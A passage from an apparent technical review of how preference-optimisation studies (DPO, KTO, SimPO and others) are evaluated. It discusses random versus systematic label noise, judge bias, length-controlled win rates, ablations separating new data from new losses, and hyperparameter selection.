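The 7B runs trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), but using LoRA made no detectable difference at 3B. Formatting explains part of the reversal, since supervised fine-tuning at 7B lost 3.9 points because correct answers were in the wrong format. A result from a small model is therefore poor evidence about a larger one, even with the same data and loss.

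Li gave all objectives the same learning rate and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, which can favor some objectives over others. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches Li's target gap of 0.5 only if the typical token of the chosen response is about 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. These values may have hurt SimPO at 1.5B, although it came first at 7B with the same ones.

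When experimenters tune each objective separately, DPO holds up well. *PORT* (2024) made rejected maths solutions by corrupting digits and tuned every method's settings extensively. DPO reached 58.9% on GSM8K, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), the best runs of DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO scored within 0.05 points of one another on average. Across the whole grid of settings, however, SimPO and length-normalised DPO did better than DPO, so a researcher who tries only a few settings would probably find that they beat it.

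KTO's results against DPO on GSM8K vary between studies, so one comparison settles little. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7B Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and got 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Li found KTO 2 points ahead at one size and almost 4 behind at another, and in *PORT* it was 4 points behind. *SeaPO* (2025), which proposes building pairs by injecting errors, reports a modest gain for KTO and slight volatility for DPO on pairs in which both responses may be correct. Such pairs are noisy, but nothing suggests that they share a spurious feature.

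Seeds need checking as well. Li found that supposedly independent runs were identical because the software passed seeds to the data sampler incorrectly. Some of the reported standard deviations are exactly 0.0, which is suspicious. After the fix, DPO at 3B had a standard deviation of 2 points over two runs.

### Random flips in place of a systematic bias

A paper's experiments often don't match the problem described in its introduction. The introduction describes annotators who favour long or flattering answers, but the experiments reverse 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels at random. *φ-DPO* (2026), for instance, discusses noise, potential bias and over-represented rejected responses, then injects "controlled noise" into the data and reports stable performance. If that noise has no pattern, the result is weak evidence of how the method handles over-represented responses.

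*DeDPO* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, argues that labels from a vision-language model differ from human labels because of systematic bias, not random noise. It also argues that correcting this bias requires information about the true preferences.

The decisive run reverses as many labels as the random-flip run, but only in pairs where the shorter response won. This run is necessary because Dr. DPO outperformed DPO under random flips but fell behind once a fifth of the pairs had length-dependent flips. A second run should use correct labels that correlate strongly with length, because label correction can't help when the labels are already correct.

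### A judge with the same bias as the labels

If the model that labelled the training pairs also scores the results, a trained model can win by matching that model's preferences. A reader can spot this when the data and evaluation sections name the same model, or two models from one family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge favours models trained on text that it or a related model generated. The study measured this by using three language models as both data generators and judges, then comparing each judge's win rates for the models trained on the generated data.

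A second judge from another developer is easy to add because it can score the saved outputs. This removes bias toward one model family's style, but not biases that most judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. Blind human ratings of a sample help more, if the raters check facts. Tasks with verifiable answers don't need a judge.

A judge related to one of the models it scores does not always change the ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), three judges from different developers ranked five models in the same order, even though Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% and GPT-4 gave them 32.7%. But those five models differed widely in ability, and two training methods applied to one model usually differ by much less than that gap of about 13 points.

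### Win rates without length control

The same work by Dubois and colleagues shows how much length alone can change a score. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. The baseline's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the model wins is

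$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The length-controlled win rate sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes answers that are a standard deviation longer. With $\phi = 1$ and no difference between instructions, the model with longer answers has a raw win rate of 68% and a length-controlled win rate of 50%.

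With length control, the baseline's score under the two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was just short of conventional significance ($p = 0.07$). Several models trained on preferences scored lower. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and one trained with KTO fell from 33.2% to 29.7%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were 32% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

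The length correction is imperfect. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving whole only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression predicted 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it requested. A lead of a few points is therefore still doubtful when the methods being compared produce answers of different lengths.

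Length control also makes the judge fairer, but it does not show whether the trained model has lost its bias toward long answers. A model that pads every answer gets no reward for the padding, but it may get no penalty either. A win rate reported without the average answer length is a warning sign. The missing experiment is one in which the same judge compares the new method's model with a DPO model prompted to write answers of the same length.

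### A new dataset and a new loss credited together

Some papers introduce both new preference pairs and a new loss, then compare the combination with DPO on the original data. Training with each loss on each dataset, four runs in total, separates the effects of the two changes. If DPO scores 60 on the old pairs and 68 on the new ones, while the new loss scores 61 and 70, the data accounts for most of the gain. The NaPO experiments include these comparisons, so readers can estimate how much its loss contributes.

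Changing one part at a time also makes a narrower claim easier to prove. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss so that any difference in results comes from the new pairs. Djuhera and colleagues fix the training procedure and vary only the dataset.

A method that uses extra information also needs a control in which that information is present but useless. *BA-DPO* (2026) learns how strongly annotators favour attributes such as gender and adjusts the loss for it. One control freezes the correction at zero, which gives plain DPO. Another assigns each judgement to a random annotator, which keeps the number of parameters the same but prevents the model from learning anything about individual annotators. A third declares the gender attribute but not the race-coded one, to test what happens to an undeclared bias.

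### Settings chosen with clean data

An experimenter who injected the flips can give robust DPO and conservative DPO the true flip rate, which a developer with real data does not have. Papers may describe this as setting a parameter to the true noise level or using its best value at each noise level. An additional run that uses one value for all noise levels, or sets it from the noisy data alone, tests the method without this advantage.

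*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) comes closer to real conditions because its method, DPO-PRO, is not given the noise level. At all of the several reported values of its robustness parameter, DPO-PRO beat DPO and Dr. DPO under heavy noise but did slightly worse than the baseline under light noise. Developers need the light-noise result because protecting against noise that is not there can reduce performance.

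Picking the best checkpoint by its test score causes the same problem, because the method with the most variable runs gains the most. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selects its DPO settings and checkpoints on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without using AlpacaEval test scores, and reports results from three training seeds.

When the bias comes from a spurious feature, held-out data from the training source is not enough to choose settings well, because it favours the length-only model in the earlier table. Some trusted, balanced pairs are also needed. DPO should be tuned on the same pairs, and one more run should add them to its training data. If that run matches the new method, the trusted pairs explain the gain, and a developer who has such pairs can keep the ordinary DPO loss.
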